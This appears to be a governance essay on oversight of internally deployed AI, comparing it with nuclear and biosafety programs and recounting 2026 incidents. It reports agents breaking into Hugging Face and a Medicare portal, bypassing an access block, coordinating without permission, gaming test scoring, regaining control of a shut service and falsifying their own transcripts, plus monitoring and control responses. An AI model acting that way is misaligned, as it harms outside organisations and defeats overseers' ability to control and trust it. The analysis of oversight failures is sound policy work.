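Stix and colleagues looked at how governments handle research on reactors, experimental aircraft, drugs and medical devices. They focused most on dangerous germs, new chemicals and new pesticides, because harm from these, like harm from AI, can spread quickly, widely and irreversibly. In these industries they found rules that require risk assessments, limit who may handle the material and require laboratories and companies to share important safety information with selected outsiders. Such rules apply to a laboratory that keeps anthrax even if it never sells any.

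Similar measures have been proposed for AI companies. A company would test a system for hidden aims before its own staff used it, restrict who could use it, and set up a board to oversee its use. It would also tell the relevant government agencies what the system could do. One difficulty is that nobody can list a new model's abilities until someone has tested it, whereas a regulator can list dangerous germs by name.

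Comparisons with nuclear weapons are more common and more disputed. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She accepts many of the critics' objections, including that a nuclear weapon is one kind of military device while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also harder to detect, private companies do much of the research, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful, partly because finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. But she reviewed only works that tried to draw lessons from the nuclear case, so her sample cannot show how many scholars think it has no lessons for AI.

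The works she reviewed disagree about secrecy. Katja Grace found that Szilard's attempts to keep early fission research secret had limited or ambiguous success. Toby Ord pointed out that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, and argued that AI companies should expect their key ideas to leak too. If they do, a company could not count on having a long lead over its rivals to finish its safety work. Zaidi and Dafoe argued that secrecy can badly damage an organisation's ability to think through its decisions.

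Spies have much more reason to steal a design than an accident report, so secrecy could hide a company's mistakes even if it fails to protect the company's lead.

In *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues prefer to compare AI with civil nuclear power, where the main worry is an accident with a useful technology. They cite research on Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that the nuclear industry's governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts while companies formally complied with the rules. They fear the same could happen with internal deployment of AI. One of them worked at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The year after the paper came out, AI agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face's systems.

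### Four cases from 2026

An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. In 2026 agents from at least three companies reached outside systems without permission:

| Incident | When it happened | Discovery and disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face announces the attack on 16 July. OpenAI links it to its own agents on 20 July and says so publicly the next day |
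| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | OpenAI knows by 12 August and tells the government on 10 September. The public hears on 24 September |
| Anthropic models break into three organisations during tests | From April | Anthropic announces it on 30 July |
| A Google agent reaches an outside system | May | Google confirms it in September |

Anadolu Agency reported that the Anthropic breaches happened in tests the company had set up wrongly. These four cases are a minimum, as METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, had already documented dozens of incidents across the major companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The two OpenAI cases can be followed step by step.

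### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. It ran them on computers that were supposed to be cut off from the internet, and it switched off some safeguards so the results would show the models' full ability. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat.

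METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored. They believed a program would check whether they had solved each task in the intended way, but OpenAI had not included that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

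The model that did most of this was for internal research only. A few staff used it, and OpenAI never meant to release it. OpenAI was testing the model at the time, which is a little different from using it for real work, but no outsider could have found its faults first.

People inside the company had several chances to. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives this sequence:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
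|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | The information did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
| 27 June | A security alert, which they traced to the test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal software service | They shut the service down, fixed the known flaws and resumed testing on 7 July |
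| 19 July | Unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | They stopped the tests and, the next day, found the link to Hugging Face |

The repair in early July also erased the agents' messages, though the people who made the repair did not know how much the messages mattered. By 8 July the agents had found another way to communicate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

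Commercial secrecy does not explain why a warning stalled between teams in the same company, as Bert Dunn's did at Babcock & Wilcox. This is also hard to call strategic overlooking, because the security staff did investigate. Secrecy may have affected Hugging Face more. In May, OpenAI's agents used Hugging Face passwords that their owners had accidentally exposed online. OpenAI has found no connection between this and the July attack, and it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI noticed the password use at the time. If someone had noticed and warned Hugging Face, it would have had about six weeks to look for other exposed passwords.

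Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters, which could not distinguish defenders from attackers, blocked the requests. The staff switched to a model they could run on their own computers. They published their account without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted them as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe.

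Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already cancelled two of them while dealing with the attack, which helped the companies realise they were investigating the same event. OpenAI might have made the connection from the passwords alone, but the public announcement gave it a good reason to ask.

Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day. OpenAI made larger changes, listed in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It is isolating its test computers more strictly, and it requires automatic monitoring of the reasoning its more capable models write as they work, whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they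 cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule addresses the power to stop work, which seems to have mattered a great deal in earlier programs.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. The company improved its monitors using what it learned from the attack, which makes this claim less impressive. At the time, it was already monitoring most of its internal programming agents, but not the tests that went wrong. In later trials, the instructions and controls that OpenAI uses for ordinary ChatGPT customers made agents over 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure. In 2025, Stix and colleagues said there was no public evidence on whether companies used internal systems with weaker safeguards. This incident is a public example of a company doing so, partly on purpose.

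### The Medicare portal

The Australian breach came first but took longer to find. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was looking up public spending on medicines for an internal test. A government statistics portal blocked its access to some information, and the agent got around the block. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had accessed patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

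Neither OpenAI nor the government noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI discovered it while searching its records for other misbehaviour after the Hugging Face attack. The company had logged it by 12 August, according to documents tabled in Australia and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI emailed the government on 10 September, and officials noticed the message the next day. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the email went to a public mailbox for reporting security problems. OpenAI said it had spent the time since August "validating and investigating the facts".

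Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained mostly about the late notification, but OpenAI didn't log the breach until about 55 days into the 84-day delay, so faster notification would have saved at most about 29 days. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach. The government set up a taskforce, and the minister responsible asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer, better-protected site. OpenAI later told an Australian inquiry that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

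### How long is 84 days?

Eighty-four days is quick by the standards of closed programs. Foreign specialists waited more than 40 years for the details of the first accident at Mayak. But AI systems change within months, whereas the vessels at Mayak changed little from year to year.

Researchers often measure AI progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time, counting the hours a skilled person would need for the same task. Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that this length was doubling about every four months, or 122 days. The delay in the Medicare case was therefore

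84 / 122 ≈ 0.7 of a doubling,

during which the length of task would grow by a factor of 2^0.7, or about 1.6. An agent that could do ten-hour tasks at the time of the breach would have a successor that could do sixteen-hour tasks by the time Canberra heard about it. (By Australian clocks the breach happened on 19 June, which makes the delay 83 days and hardly changes the result.)

The answer depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, estimated it at 89 days for the period since 2024, which would make the delay 0.94 of a doubling. But METR also says that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and the best models had reached about that level by the spring. It is therefore uncertain whether the trend continued at the same rate through the summer.

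Task length also measures ability, not danger. An agent that can work 1.6 times as long is not necessarily 1.6 times as likely to break into a government website, and better training could make a break-in less likely. The calculation shows only how far the technology may advance before outsiders hear about a fault. A simpler comparison also suggests that it advances before they hear. OpenAI began releasing its next main model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, a week before it emailed the Australian government.

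### Where AI differs from earlier closed programs

AI companies are more open than Mayak. They publish system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities and safety test results. They also release models related to the ones they keep internal. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model similar in size to OpenAI's internal one, took part in the Hugging Face attack with reduced safeguards. Outsiders could study the commercial version and might have found some of the same tendencies.

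These advantages are weakest for the systems that worry Stix and colleagues most. A company that never releases a model may never publish a system card for it, and a related model that it does release can behave quite differently. Of 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI selected for METR because the agents had used the main message board, 1,074 came from the internal model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI may have run many more agents with one model than the other, so these counts don't show how often each model's agents used the board. However, OpenAI had trained the internal model to be unusually persistent.

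A company that runs a model only on its own servers can change or switch off every copy without flying tapes to Riyadh, as the Army did to repair the Patriot. But it still has to know where the copies are. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported that all work with the internal model's family had stopped, but they later found another version and shut it down on 29 July.

Some of a model's faults may also remain after it is switched off, whereas a faulty tank at Mayak could not cause its replacement to leak. OpenAI trained the July agents while agents were already exchanging messages without permission, and says that its training rewarded some of the cheating. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left on the company's systems and used it to regain control of the software service.

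Investigators of AI accidents have a great advantage because models write down much of their reasoning. Investigators at Chernobyl had no comparable record. METR could read why agents joined the attack, and some had written that it was unauthorised before taking part. But some agents looked for ways to falsify these transcripts, and METR found falsified passages in about 7% of those it examined. All were small, obvious experiments, though more skilful falsification would have been harder to find.

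Commercial secrets also have no declassification date. Most American classified records come up for automatic declassification after 25 years, although nuclear secrets are exempt. A company can keep its accident reports forever, or destroy many of them when it no longer needs them. OpenAI limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, to protect its intellectual property, even though it had invited the investigation. METR's private report to the company had contained more than 100.

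### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside a company with access to its unreleased systems. They are the nearest thing the AI industry has to cleared critics. METR has tried two versions of this:

| | Pilot at four companies, February–March 2026 | Hugging Face investigation, July–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The companies' most capable internal models, and private information about how they used and monitored AI | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages and nine OpenAI researchers, but not the main model itself |
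| Subject | Whether internal agents could start running without permission | Seven agreed questions about the agents' behaviour |
| Limits | A company could leave without anyone being told, and could remove its private information | OpenAI set the dates and could remove private information |
| Power to stop work | None | None |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them hard to shut down. METR expected the danger to grow within months. It published the report in May, so the companies had a fairly accurate general warning before the July attack. Like the Sandia engineers with their burnt circuit boards, the evaluators could explain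 the hazard but could not make anyone act on it.

The companies had no right to approve the pilot report, which is an improvement on earlier arrangements. METR acknowledges that it still faces pressure because it depends on good relations with the companies, and says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor closely relevant. JASON's scientists also needed sponsors, but they had university jobs to go back to.

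The Hugging Face investigation was narrower. METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. Its three investigators spent six days at the company. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says they were asked to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly everything it read came from the last week. Either way, the investigators could not examine the signs that staff had seen in May. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response, which would show whether the company had learned.

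METR's analysis also had a technical weakness. The transcripts were so long that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of them. If that model tends to overlook a certain kind of misbehaviour, it could have missed it in the transcripts as well, a common-mode failure. METR checked what it could by hand and warned that its AI analysts were often unreliable.

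METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious, or at least review the company's own investigation. A commenter on a forum copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, went further, proposing to give a neutral body the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have, by law if necessary. The comment has a point about scope, since an air-crash investigator who could not examine the airline's maintenance or its response to earlier warnings would miss a good deal.

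### Employees who speak out

Employees can see things that a visitor with six days and seven questions cannot. An internal team at OpenAI noticed the agents' messages about six weeks before the attack, but its information did not reach the people who needed it. An employee who takes a warning outside the company also risks their career and possibly a lot of money. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised the company. It dropped those terms after journalists reported them.

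California has since given some of these employees legal protection. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars large AI developers from punishing staff responsible for handling serious safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities. The companies must also give the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI, and report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it.

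That is about half the time OpenAI took to tell Australia after logging the Medicare breach. But the California law's definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or a clear increase in the risk of catastrophe, so it probably would not have covered an agent reading health statistics. Near misses of this kind are what earlier programs most often failed to pass on, and the law still lets companies decide whether to report them.
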